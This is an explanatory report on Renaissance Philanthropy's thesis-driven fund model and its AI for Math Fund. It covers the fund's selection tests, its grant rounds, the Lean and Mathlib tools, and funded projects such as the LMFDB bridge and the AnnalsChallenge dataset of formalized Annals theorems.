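# Renaissance Philanthropy and its AI for Math Fund

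## What Renaissance Philanthropy is and how its funds work

Renaissance Philanthropy is a US nonprofit that designs and runs time-limited charitable funds for wealthy people who want to support science and technology. Tom Kalil, its chief executive, launched it in May 2024. Donors supply the money, and an expert in the field decides which projects get it. One of its funds, the AI for Math Fund, has committed $31.5 million from the trading firm XTX Markets to open tools, datasets and research for AI-assisted mathematics.

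Kalil worked on science and technology policy in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and from 2017 he led science partnerships at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), Eric Schmidt credited Kalil with a key role in launching the $40 billion National Nanotechnology Initiative and the BRAIN Initiative, a federal neuroscience program. Kumar Garg, the president, also worked in the White House science office under Obama and then at Schmidt Futures, where he was vice president of partnerships. The Schmidts gave Renaissance Philanthropy its founding donation. Kalil declined to disclose its size in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution*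 (2024).

According to Renaissance Philanthropy, its team helped design focused research organizations while at Schmidt Futures. These are time-limited nonprofit teams that each build one piece of scientific infrastructure. The newer funds keep the time limit but spread the money over many teams. The 2024 article *How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech* pointed out that Kalil and Garg were entering a field already crowded with advisers and intermediaries, though few of those worked on science.

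### Why the very rich give so little

Kalil's case starts from a 2018 study by the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, which found that the nearly 2,000 US individuals and families worth more than $500 million gave away an average of 1.2% of their assets a year. (Renaissance's later guide for donors repeats the figure but dates it to 2023, so either the rate has not changed or the guide is reusing an older figure.) At that rate, a family with $500 million gives $6 million a year, and its fortune keeps growing as long as it earns more than 1.2% after taxes and spending. Many donors have promised to give away at least half of their wealth in their lifetimes, and giving at this rate makes that promise hard to keep.

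Kalil and Anna McKelvey, who works on similar funds at Alpha Epsilon, argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that ambitious giving depends on somebody who can spot talent early. Their model is Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division at the Rockefeller Foundation and bet that physics could transform biology. Between 1954 and 1965, 18 Nobel Prizes went to work in molecular biology. The foundation had funded 15 of the winners, on average 19 years before the prize.

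Most rich people don't employ someone like Weaver and don't want to. Some are still running companies, and others don't want to supervise a staff, dislike the publicity that comes with a foundation, or wouldn't know where to look. So they leave the money unspent or give it to a famous university. Investors don't fill the gap either. In the Chronicle interview, Kalil gave the example of an open dataset, which venture capitalists won't fund because everyone can use it for free, however much research it would speed up.

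### How a thesis-driven fund runs

Renaissance's remedy is the thesis-driven fund, a philanthropic fund with a stated goal, a fixed lifetime and an expert leader who chooses the grants. The template is venture capital. Renaissance Philanthropy's *The Fund Model* compares donors to the limited partners who put up a venture fund's money, and the fund leader to the general partner who picks the companies. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Thesis-Driven Philanthropic Funds*, a playbook for donors and would-be leaders, gives the fullest account of how the funds work.

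First, somebody writes the thesis. It sets out a goal, a period (such as three or five years), the cost, how the fund will spend the money and how to tell whether the fund is working. The goal has to be narrow, so building a certain number of important datasets would qualify, but "more research on this disease" would not. The thesis must also explain why the goal has only now become achievable and what would happen without the fund.

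Renaissance allows six to twelve months to set up a fund and spends much of that time finding a leader. Its staff look for candidates in a field and take on the best as fellows, usually with six months of part-time or full-time pay and small grants for workshops to refine the thesis. A fund can also start with a donor who has a subject in mind, or with an idea that does not yet have a leader.

The next step is to find an anchor donor, who pays for all or the first large part of the fund. Renaissance sets the minimum at 20–30% of the target, and a fellow who cannot raise that does not get a fund. Elsewhere in its playbook, Renaissance sets a higher bar, that the anchor gift should let the leader achieve the desired impact even if no other donor joins. A gift near the minimum can meet both conditions only if it is enough to do the essential work, in which case the full target is more of an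 aspiration than a budget.

Once the anchor funding arrives, the fund's leader makes the grants and can also help form new teams. Renaissance handles administration (grant systems, personnel and accounts) and helps raise more money. The fund is supposed to close at the end of its period, leaving in place whatever arrangements its thesis included for continuing the work.

The Talent Mobility Fund is an example of such a fund. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer who left the Biden White House in 2022, thought that scientists and engineers were underusing existing visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap. Her plan was to increase their use without trying to change the law. No single organization could do that, since employers, law firms, government agencies and nonprofits each had a part in it. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, and Eric Schmidt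 backed the idea early, and other donors followed.

Donors choose the thesis and the leader, then give up the vote on individual grants. They may advise and make introductions, but they judge the leader on the whole portfolio. The leader controls the grants and can usually keep another job, which is how Renaissance hopes to attract people who would never join a foundation. In return, the leader must meet a deadline and, unless one donor covers everything, raise the rest of the money. Grantees deal with one person instead of several donors. Renaissance has the least visible power, and perhaps the earliest, because it chooses the fellows before most donors have heard of them.

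A donor who sets up an in-house foundation keeps all of these decisions but has to build a staff. Kalil and McKelvey warn that a foundation that wants a strategy for AI can spend years hiring before it makes a grant. Once hired, its staff can stay with a subject for decades and build on what they learn, as Weaver's did. A donor-advised fund takes far less work to set up. The donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants at any time. The account comes with no goal and no expert, and US law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. A donor can still use the account alongside a thesis-driven fund by recommending a grant to that fund.

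The most similar model is the collaborative fund, in which several donors pool their money and often vote on the grants. Kalil and McKelvey think that voting produces a collection of each donor's favorites, whereas an ambitious goal needs projects that reinforce one another. They concede that the differences "are not always advantages". Renaissance's playbook also lists cases where a donor should not start a thesis-driven fund. If one existing team could fix the problem, the donor should pay that team instead. The model also fails when donors will realistically give less than the plan needs, when the leader cannot raise funds, or when the goal is to solve everything in a field at once.

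### The argument from scale

The most ambitious claim for the model is that a donor can give away much more money "without a drop-off in effectiveness" by backing fund leaders, each of whom keeps up with dozens of grantees. Kalil and McKelvey put the limit for a donor who deals with each grantee personally at $10–100 million a year. Past that point, the donor has no time for more relationships, and existing grantees cannot absorb more money.

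Suppose, for illustration, that a donor can keep track of 20 grantees and each can use $2 million a year. The donor can then give at most $40 million a year. If the donor instead keeps track of 20 fund leaders, and each leader has 30 grantees of the same size, the total is $1.2 billion a year.

The part about time is hard to dispute, since delegation lets people do more. The part about absorption also depends on there being 600 grantees about as good as the original 20, and on the leaders finding them. Kalil and McKelvey would answer that an expert's job is to find and assemble such teams. That is plausible in a neglected field, but less so in one where every fund leader is trying to fund the same few laboratories. Kalil and McKelvey offer no data for the claim or for the $10–100 million range.

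Renaissance's own record does not yet settle the matter. Renaissance raised $268 million for its own programs in its first two years, or about $134 million a year from all its donors combined. Kalil and McKelvey estimate that a single very active donor could manage only a little less alone.

Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to charitable giving. Hughes-Smith is not confident in those figures but expects a lot of new money, and calls the difficulty of placing it "the absorption problem". If even a tenth of the lower figure arrives, people who can find good projects will be scarcer than donors.

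### Who sets the agenda, and who pays afterwards

A fund needs an anchor donor to exist, so a bottleneck in some field gets a fund only if a rich person finds it interesting, however good the thesis is. Renaissance responds to worries about donor control by saying that donors defer on strategy to the expert who leads the fund and chooses its grants. This addresses meddling in how a fund is run, but not donors' influence over which subjects get funds.

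The objection is weaker because the same donor with a private foundation would have at least as much say over the subject and more over the grants, and because some of the funds have several backers. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds*, the Open Source for Science Fund began with $20 million from Biohub and Wellcome, two large funders of biomedical research, and has support from the Kavli Foundation and the Research Software Alliance. Having more donors still does not give the public control, and how much this matters depends on the subject. Few people outside mathematics have reason to care which software library gets a grant. But another fund, the Arctic Stabilization Initiative, develops interventions meant to slow the loss of summer sea ice, and a great many people who are not donors have a stake in its agenda.

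The funds' fixed lifetime is a more practical problem. Unlike a field demonstration or a dataset, shared software is never finished, because somebody has to repair it whenever the systems around it change and review what new contributors add. Renaissance promotes its model as requiring no long-term commitment, and donors who like it for that reason are poorly suited to funding this upkeep.

Sarah Cone makes the general case for permanence in a 2026 cover story for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. She complains that today's billionaires give to old universities, whereas Carnegie and Rockefeller founded new institutions, and that a preference for quick, measurable results means too little funding for work whose benefits take decades to show. She is mainly criticizing gifts to universities such as Harvard, and a thesis-driven fund is at least an attempt to build something new. But her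 point about time applies to such a fund, and Kalil and McKelvey's own best example supports it. Weaver worked for a permanent foundation with its own staff, and the prizes came 19 years after the funding, so a five-year fund would have closed before the prizes could count as its results.

Renaissance requires every thesis to include a plan for sustaining the work after the fund ends. It also runs funds for upkeep: the Open Source for Science Fund sustains software that scientists already rely on, and the Mathlib Initiative pays professionals to support a volunteer-built library of mathematics. Impetus Grants, a fund for research on aging that the playbook presents as a model, continued under one of its original apprentices, Lada Nuzhna, after its founder, Martin Borch Jensen, moved on. These are sensible responses, and they also suggest that end dates are flexible when the work proves worth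 continuing. But a fund for shared software needs a named next funder. Cone recounts that Carnegie would not build a town a library until the town had committed to paying for its operation, which is a stronger condition than Renaissance's requirement of a plan.

### What the $533 million counts

Investors in a venture fund can eventually judge its manager by their financial returns. Donors to a Renaissance fund get no financial returns, so they depend on the measures that the fund leader wrote into the thesis, some of which are qualitative, and on what Renaissance reports about itself.

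Renaissance has mostly reported how much money it has brought in or directed and what it has launched. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Kalil and Garg wrote that it had "catalyzed" more than $214 million in its first year and started more than ten initiatives. In May 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) put the two-year total at more than $533 million, across 22 programs and funds in five countries. Of this, $268 million was for programs that Renaissance manages, and it had "unlocked" the other $265 million for other organizations.

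"Unlocked" therefore means money that went, or will go, to somebody else. The announcement doesn't explain how Renaissance counts it. Kalil and Garg write in their letter that Renaissance "matched funders to high impact organizations", and the organization's Idealist profile, *Renaissance Philanthropy*, lists advising donors and arranging partnerships among its activities, so the figure presumably includes gifts that followed an introduction or some advice. It is unclear how large a part Renaissance must have played for a gift to count, or whether a pledge counts before the donor pays. It is harder still to know how much of the money the donors would have given anyway. Renaissance asks its fund leaders to address this in every thesis, and it would be reasonable to ask for the same analysis of the $265 million. Until it publishes one, the $268 million is the better measure of the organization's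 size, though neither figure measures results.

Gates Foundation records confirm some of the funding. The foundation's *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund* (2025) lists $3 million over 28 months for AI coaching of teachers in Africa. A second record lists $550,000 over 11 months to coordinate the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, which aims to double the rate at which low-income middle school students learn mathematics. These records don't show whether the students learn faster, which would require an evaluation of the teaching tools.

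Kalil and Garg seem aware of the gap. Their letter set a goal for 2025 and beyond of moving from "proof-of-concept" to proof of impact. The playbook also says leaders should be open about failures, and it praises Impetus Grants for arranging with a journal to publish negative results. But its evidence that Impetus works mostly concerns process. Impetus made 98 grants, took three weeks to reach decisions, and gave nearly a quarter of the grants to graduate students and postdocs. This shows that the fund was fast and reached younger people, but not that the science was better than what slower funders supported.

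Renaissance listed twelve funds in May 2026. Besides those already mentioned, they include the Chimaera Fund, which supports field demonstrations of naturally occurring hydrogen as an energy source, a program on AI in education, a fund for technology that improves social services, and a fund that guarantees loans for sustainable infrastructure. In September the economist Jennifer Doleac (2026) announced in *What's next* that she was building another fund, to reduce crime and violence. Renaissance also has training programs and networks, which Renaissance Philanthropy's *Programs* presents as a way of finding future leaders. One of them, the Big if True Science accelerator, teaches scientists to design and lead large coordinated research programs.

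None of these has AI safety as its stated aim. AI appears throughout the list as a tool for teaching, science or mathematics. Open Philanthropy, which also funds a good deal of AI safety research, recommended $250,000 for the accelerator under its Abundance & Growth heading.

### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

The mathematics fund depends on proof assistants, software in which the user writes a proof as code and the computer checks every step. Until recently, most mathematicians worked without them. Much of the funded work builds on Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

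Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, if *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, then *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), and the proof is over. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The two `obtain` lines extract *a* and *b* from the assumptions that *m* and *n* are even. The last line gives *a* + *b* as half of the sum, and `omega`, an automatic procedure, does the arithmetic. If a step did not follow, Lean would reject the proof.

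The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, the open-source library of mathematics written in Lean, whose community reviews each addition. Translating ordinary mathematical prose into code like this is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as typed, so someone still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician intended.

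## How the AI for Math Fund chooses projects

XTX Markets, the donor, is a London trading firm that the mathematician Alex Gerko founded in 2015. It uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments. In 2023 the firm set up the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Half of the money is for the first openly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Project Numina, a nonprofit based in France, won the first of the smaller progress prizes in 2024, and XTX Markets later announced a €3 million research grant to Numina.

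The AI for Math Fund, which XTX and Renaissance launched in December 2024, pays in advance for work such as datasets and software libraries. Prizes work when a judge can recognize the result, so they are less suited to this kind of work, which has no clear point of completion.

### What the fund is for

In the launch release, which Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024) reproduces, Kalil said that AI and mathematics could together advance fundamental mathematics, the reasoning of AI systems, and verifiable code. Verifiable code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), he gave a more concrete goal: a digital assistant for mathematicians like the ones programmers already had. Kalil attached no number or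 deadline to these goals, so they are looser than the narrow, measurable ones that Renaissance's playbook recommends.

Verifiable code is the aim that bears on AI safety. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a program at ARIA, a British government research agency, Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it, and that AI should therefore produce proofs along with the code. People would then have to understand the specification and trust the proof checker, but not read the whole program. The most likely benefit is software and infrastructure that are harder for people or AI to attack, which is a smaller benefit than control of advanced AI. ARIA's program began in 2024 with the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann had shifted its focus to society's resilience because timely international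 agreement looked less likely.

In *Proof Positive*, Kalil makes a similar case for the mathematics fund and goes as far as to speak of "foolproof, hack-proof code". This is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties in its specification. A program that provably computes the right answer can still leak a password through how long it takes to run.

Better AI reasoning, on the other hand, advances capability and is useful for almost anything, including building stronger AI. Mathematical discovery has little direct bearing on safety either way. But a grant can't easily support one of the three without the others. A system that can verify real software has to reason well, and a proof assistant automatically checks every attempted proof, which gives developers the feedback they need to train a reasoning model. One of the funded projects, at Imperial College London, is building a public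 dataset of formalized theorem statements that AI companies can use as freely as anyone else. Jasutan, in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, describes it as training data for AI systems.

A donor who cared mainly about safety would probably do better to pay for software verification directly, as ARIA does. The fund probably has little effect on the pace of AI, because AI companies spend far more than $31.5 million on reasoning.

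### From 280 submissions to 29 grants

Constantin (2024) posted the fund's call for applications, *AI for Math Fund announcement*, on December 5, 2024, to a mailing list for homotopy type theory, a branch of logic with close ties to proof assistants. Applicants had until January 10, 2025, to submit a brief application through a web form. Renaissance would then invite the best applicants to write full proposals for grants of up to $1 million, lasting up to two years. Academics, companies, nonprofits and individual programmers could all apply.

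The call had four categories:

- production-grade software tools, for example for autoformalization or for generating proofs
- open datasets of theorems, proofs and problems
- field building, such as textbooks and courses
- "breakthrough ideas", meaning research with a high risk of failure and a large payoff if it works

Keeping the last category separate makes sense because a reviewer choosing between a textbook and a speculative idea will tend to pick the textbook, which is almost certain to be finished by the end of the grant.

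Constantin listed seven advisers. The best known is Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Anima Anandkumar is a professor of computing at Caltech, and Albert Q. Jiang was then a researcher at the French AI company Mistral. The other four were Jia Deng, Simon Frieder, Mike Frumkin and Sean Welleck. When Renaissance announced the fund, it did not name a leader of the kind its model calls for or explain how much the advisers' opinions would count in the final choice.

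The results came on September 17, 2025, eight months after the first deadline and about five months later than Renaissance planned. By comparison, Impetus Grants took three weeks. The University of Cambridge, where one of the winning teams works, reported that the fund received 280 submissions and made 29 awards. XTX had doubled the funding to $18 million because so many of the applications were good, a reason Tao also gave in a post about the awards.

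About 10% of submissions won a grant, and the average grant was about $620,000. The 280 submissions may well include brief applications that never became full proposals. If so, more than 10% of applicants invited to submit a full proposal won a grant. At the same average size, the original $9.2 million would have paid for about 15 projects, so the increase funded roughly half the winners.

The increase also illustrates the influence a donor keeps under this model. XTX did not need to vote on individual grants to have a large effect on the outcome, because it could see how strong the field was and then decide how far down the list the money would reach. A fund with six donors would have had to persuade each of them to give more.

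### The two tests

To be chosen, a project must be unlikely to happen otherwise and able to advance the whole field. The fund has softened its wording of the first requirement. At launch it sought projects "unlikely to occur under business-as-usual conditions", but the later wording, which the University of Cambridge repeats, is "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario". Taken literally, the later version excludes almost nothing, because nearly any project is less likely to happen without money. The stricter reading is more useful, and it fits the fund's explanation that it wants important work that no single academic or industry lab has an incentive to do.

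A little arithmetic shows how the tests work together. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the work gets done with the grant, *p*₀ the chance that it gets done without it, and *V* its value to the field. The grant's expected contribution is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*.

The first test is about *p*₀ and the second is about *V*. Suppose a dataset has a value of 10, and *p*₀ is 0.75 because a company would probably release something equivalent anyway. If the grant raises the probability to a *p*₁ of 0.95, it contributes 2. A software tool has a value of only 5, but nobody else is likely to build it, so *p*₀ is 0.1. If *p*₁ is 0.7, that grant contributes 3. At equal cost, the tool is the better choice, although it is half as valuable and more likely to fail. Timing complicates this calculation, because if somebody else would have finished the same dataset two years later, the grant contributes two years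 of use.

The tests conflict somewhat, because the more useful a project is to everybody, the more people have a reason to do it. A project passes both tests if its benefit is spread so widely that no single person or group will pay for it, or if the people able to do the work get no credit for it.

Lean users gave examples of this on their chat forum within hours of the launch. Morrison (2024), in *AI for Math fund*, listed a dozen pieces of missing infrastructure, including a standard way to connect Lean to language models and better tools for extracting training data. Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, thought such tools get little attention because academic hiring does not reward people for making them. A reviewer applying the first test should look for a specific reason like this why capable people have not done the work.

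The same discussion shows that the test is hard to apply. One item on Morrison's list was a replacement for the aging program through which other software sends commands to Lean and reads back the results. Leni Aniva answered that Pantograph, a tool Aniva was already developing for a research project, could take over that role. If the fund had paid somebody else to write a replacement, it might have duplicated Pantograph, or it might have produced something sturdier than a tool whose development depended on one research project. Another participant pointed out that the people with the strongest incentive to build tools are those who need them for something else. Without grants there would still be tools, but many would fit only their developers' own projects. Since some version of such a tool will exist anyway, the reviewer should ask what the money adds, such as documentation, repairs, or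 compatibility with other software.

The second test is easier to apply. For premise selection, which means finding earlier theorems in a library that are likely to help with a new proof, Jason Rute, who builds AI tools for proof assistants, asked whether the tool is fast and cheap enough to use, whether it runs on recent versions of Lean, and what happens when somebody adds or changes a definition. A reviewer can ask an applicant these questions before the award, and the fund can count the tool's users afterward.

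The first test has no such count, because nobody observes what would have happened without the grant. Applicants know the most about their alternatives, but they have a reason to play them down. Reviewers still have to guess, though they can look for firmer evidence, such as rejections from other funders or a prototype left unfinished for years.

The roughly 250 unsuccessful submissions could help show whether the winning projects needed the fund's money. If most of the rejected projects went ahead without it, the winners might have too. But the comparison is fair only for good proposals that the fund turned down for lack of money. If reviewers did their job, they also rejected some projects because those would have happened anyway, and including them would make the fund look less necessary than it was. With 29 winners, even a careful comparison would be rough, but it would still be better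 evidence than the applicants' own predictions.

Whether a project needs the funding can also change after the award. ARIA applies nearly the same test to its programs, which must be unlikely to succeed without its intervention. Ammann reports that AI progressed faster than ARIA expected and that the agency therefore moved £18 million, originally meant for fine-tuning AI models, into open-source tools for verification.

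### The money since 2025, and the second round

The AI for Math Fund began with $9.2 million, grew to $18 million with the first awards, and then reached $31.5 million with a further $13.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) dates its release on the last increase March 5, 2025, but the year must be a mistake. The release describes the 29 winners the fund announced in September 2025 and invites applications by March 30, 2026. XTX's news list also places it directly before a $40 million scholarship commitment that XTX Markets (2026) announced on April 1, 2026. All the announced money comes from XTX, and the total excludes $10 million that Gerko gave separately for Lean and Mathlib.

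Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for micro-grants and other field building. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the grants range from $100,000 to $1 million and last 12 to 24 months. At the first round's average grant size, the $10.5 million would pay for about 17 grants. Applicants sent an abstract by March 30, and Renaissance was to invite full proposals by early May and decide in August 2026. All code, datasets and research outputs must be open-access, with preprints in public repositories. This condition helps with the second test, since a tool that only its makers can use does little for the field.

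Searches in early December 2026 found no list of winners. The decisions may be late, or Renaissance may have made them without announcing them.

One applicant, the Phaenarete Project, published its proposal. *Toward the Resolution of Hilbert's Eighth Problem (Riemann Hypothesis) through Human‑AI Collaboration* (2026) proposed 18 months of work toward the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It also promised an open-source system of AI agents, a public record of every dead end and at least 500 lemmas formalized in Lean. The applicants argued that the tools and methods would stay useful even if the work produced no proof. A reviewer who agreed would still have to apply the first test to those by-products separately, since others might formalize the lemmas or build a similar system of agents, however hard the hypothesis is to prove.

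The fund now offers seed grants of up to $100,000 and reviews applications as they arrive. Technion's *Renaissance Foundation*, a notice to researchers at the Israeli university, describes the grants as faster-moving 12-month awards for testing early ideas that could grow into larger projects. They support the same kinds of work as the main round, including workshops and teaching materials.

The fund also offered summer fellowships to add students to projects it already supported. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* (2026) advertised seven places, each with a team from the 2025 round, from June 15 to August 21, 2026. Each fellow was to receive $20,000–30,000. Some places were open to undergraduates, but one, on building grammar rules into a language model so that it writes valid formal statements, was only for PhD students. Renaissance offered to pay for relocation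 travel where necessary but could not sponsor visas.

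## What the first grants paid for and produced

The first 29 grants paid for datasets, links between mathematical software systems, automatic provers, tools for users and students, and some speculative theory. Renaissance Philanthropy still lists 28 titles for the 29 awards. Much of the portfolio involves Lean. *AI for Math fund projects* (Morrison, 2025) counts 17 abstracts that mention it.

The table shows nine projects that universities have described publicly. The four published sums total about $2.5 million, or 14% of the $18 million, which is too little to show how the fund divided its money among kinds of work.

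| What it builds | Project | Recipients | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements | Kevin Buzzard, Imperial College London | |
| Links between systems | Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases | Chris Birkbeck, East Anglia; David Roe and Andrew Sutherland, MIT | $362,000 (East Anglia's share) |
| Links between systems | Bridging Proof and Computation | Anton Leykin, Georgia Tech, with South Carolina, Warwick and Cornell | |
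| Provers and proof search | DEEPER | Cezary Kaliszyk, Melbourne; Martin Suda and Jan Jakubův, Czech Technical University | $1 million |
| Provers and proof search | A Principled Approach to Proof Search | Raghu Meka, UCLA; Pravesh Kothari, Princeton | |
| Provers and proof search | Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs | Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski, York | £114,000 |
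| Tools for users | Copilots for Isabelle | Andrei Popescu, Sheffield, with Copenhagen and King's College London | about $1 million |
| Tools for users | Document-Level Autoformalization | Maryna Viazovska, Viktor Kunčak and Antoine Bosselut, EPFL | |
| Speculative theory | New Categorical and Topological Foundations for AI and Machine Learning | Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò, Cambridge | |

Judging by their titles, several of the others fit the same groups. *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* is presumably a dataset, *LeanTutor* sounds like a teaching tool, and *Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib* should help users navigate the library. The MIT News article *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* names three more recipients: Anshula Gandhi, Gireeja Ranade and Damiano Testa.

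### From a database entry to a Lean proof

The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) is a free online encyclopedia of number theory. It covers about 85 million mathematical objects, according to the counts for each section in *LMFDB* (Roe, 2026). Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* says the database contains over a billion concrete statements, compared with about 100,000 results in Mathlib. Mathlib had grown to 281,979 theorems by July 2026, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026), but the LMFDB still has more than 3,000 statements for each of those theorems.

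Proving all of these in Lean would be mostly wasted effort, because nobody will ever need most of them. According to MIT News, Roe argues that the search for a proof involves vastly more facts than the finished proof. The project therefore aims to make database facts available in Lean as unproved assertions. People and AI systems can search them freely, and only the few used in a proof need to be proved themselves.

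Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses a fact of this kind, about the rational points on a particular curve. Sutherland says that existing software verifies it easily but that nobody could realistically do so by hand, and that it may be hard to formalize.

*Torsion subgroups of elliptic curves in Lean* (Angdinata and Birkbeck, 2026) works through a simpler case, the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*³ + 8. Two points on such a curve can be added to get a third, with a "point at infinity" acting as zero. A point has finite order if adding it to itself enough times gives the point at infinity. The LMFDB records which rational points on a curve have finite order. This curve has two such points, (−2, 0) and the point at infinity.

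Lean can interpret that entry only if Mathlib defines everything in it. Mathlib represents an elliptic curve over the rational numbers as five coefficients, here (0, 0, 0, 0, 8), together with a proof that a quantity called the discriminant isn't zero. According to *Lean LMFDB Bridge Project*, the guide to the project's code, contributors add missing definitions to Mathlib and then link the LMFDB's explanation of each term to its Mathlib counterpart. A script collects the links.

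The entry can then become a Lean proposition without a proof. A proof that uses it relies on the LMFDB's calculation being correct and the two definitions matching. Lean checks the rest of the argument and can list the unproved assertions it depends on.

Somebody has to prove the entry to remove the need to trust the calculation. A theorem that Lutz and Nagell proved in the 1930s makes this a finite task. On a curve *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* with whole-number coefficients, every point of finite order (other than the one at infinity) has whole-number coordinates, and either *y* = 0 or *y*² divides 4*a*³ + 27*b*². Here 4*a*³ + 27*b*² is 1,728, so apart from its sign *y* can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24. Since *x*³ = *y*² − 8, *y*² − 8 must also be a cube, which leaves (−2, 0), (1, ±3) and (2, ±4) as the only possible points.

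Doubling (−2, 0) gives the point at infinity, so that point has finite order. Doubling any of the other four gives a point with *x* = −7/4. If one of them had finite order, its double would too, and would have whole-number coordinates. Since −7/4 is not a whole number, none of the four has finite order, and the database entry is correct.

Birkbeck, working with ChatGPT and Claude Code, formalized a more general version of the Lutz–Nagell theorem in a day. In March 2026 Angdinata was automating the calculation that follows it. This calculation uses the divisors of 4*a*³ + 27*b*², which are slow to find by trial and error when the number is huge, but the LMFDB may already contain the factorization. Lean can verify the factorization by multiplying the factors together and checking that each is prime. Data like this, which makes a claim easy to check even if the data was hard to find, is called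 a certificate.

Some entries will be much harder to prove. Roe hopes to give each page of the database a Lean file that proves some of the page's claims, but calls completeness claims a challenge. Proving that the database contains every object of some kind up to a certain size requires checking the listed objects and showing that none are missing. For now, users rely on informal checks, which vary from section to section.

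The project has become more ambitious since Roe first described it in *Lean and the LMFDB* (2024), which ruled out both certificates and connections to AI tools. MIT's announcement of a January 2027 workshop, *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean*, includes certificates in the work that participants will continue. The change is probably due to faster formalization, since proving entries is more attractive when a theorem takes a day. The work is still in progress. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a new version of the project's code from November 1, 2026, and Angdinata has a research post on the grant until August 2027.

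### Fifty theorem statements from the Annals

Buzzard's dataset takes its theorems from recent journal papers. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, the first release from the grant. It contains the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top mathematics journals. Each result is stated in Lean without a formal proof.

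Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Once people have written the right statement, an AI system can no longer prove a slightly easier one by mistake. In Felix's *Imperial mathematician receives grant to formalise theorems with AI* (2025), Buzzard said that once a machine can supply the Lean proof, "we have digitised the paper, we have checked it for errors". That would be a step toward a tool for refereeing papers.

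The team, most of them mathematicians at Imperial, wrote the statements by hand over ten months. They first read all 207 eligible papers and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state. A rating of 1 means Mathlib already has all the definitions, and a 5 means formalizing the definitions would be a major research project. The rating does not measure how hard the theorem is to prove. Some easily stated theorems in the set depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages.

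| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Statements written | Proved in Lean by October 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The dataset's main selling point is trust, but expert review alone would have left errors in it. After the team had reviewed all 50 formalizations, it ran several audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which found mistakes in 11 of them (22%). In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One paper, for example, bounds a positive quantity by an expression that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. The team fixed the problems before release, and nobody had found another by the time of the paper.

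AnnalsChallenge went live on LeanEval, a public leaderboard, on August 17, 2026, and within seven weeks entrants had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. A prover from the company Axiom Math had proved all 40, a system using GPT-5.6 had proved 34, and one using DeepSeek V4 had proved 33. The ranking means little because entrants chose how much computing power and human help to use, but the proofs did pass Lean's checks. When Imperial announced the grant, Jasutan had described the existing technology as limited to school-level mathematics.

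AnnalsChallenge won't be useful for long as a test of the best systems, because 80% of its theorems have already been proved. The definitions the team added to Mathlib are probably its more lasting contribution. The definitions Mathlib still lacks are now the bottleneck, and they skew the dataset. It covers 20 of the 50 eligible papers in number theory, but only 2 of 29 on partial differential equations and none of the 16 on Lie groups and related subjects.

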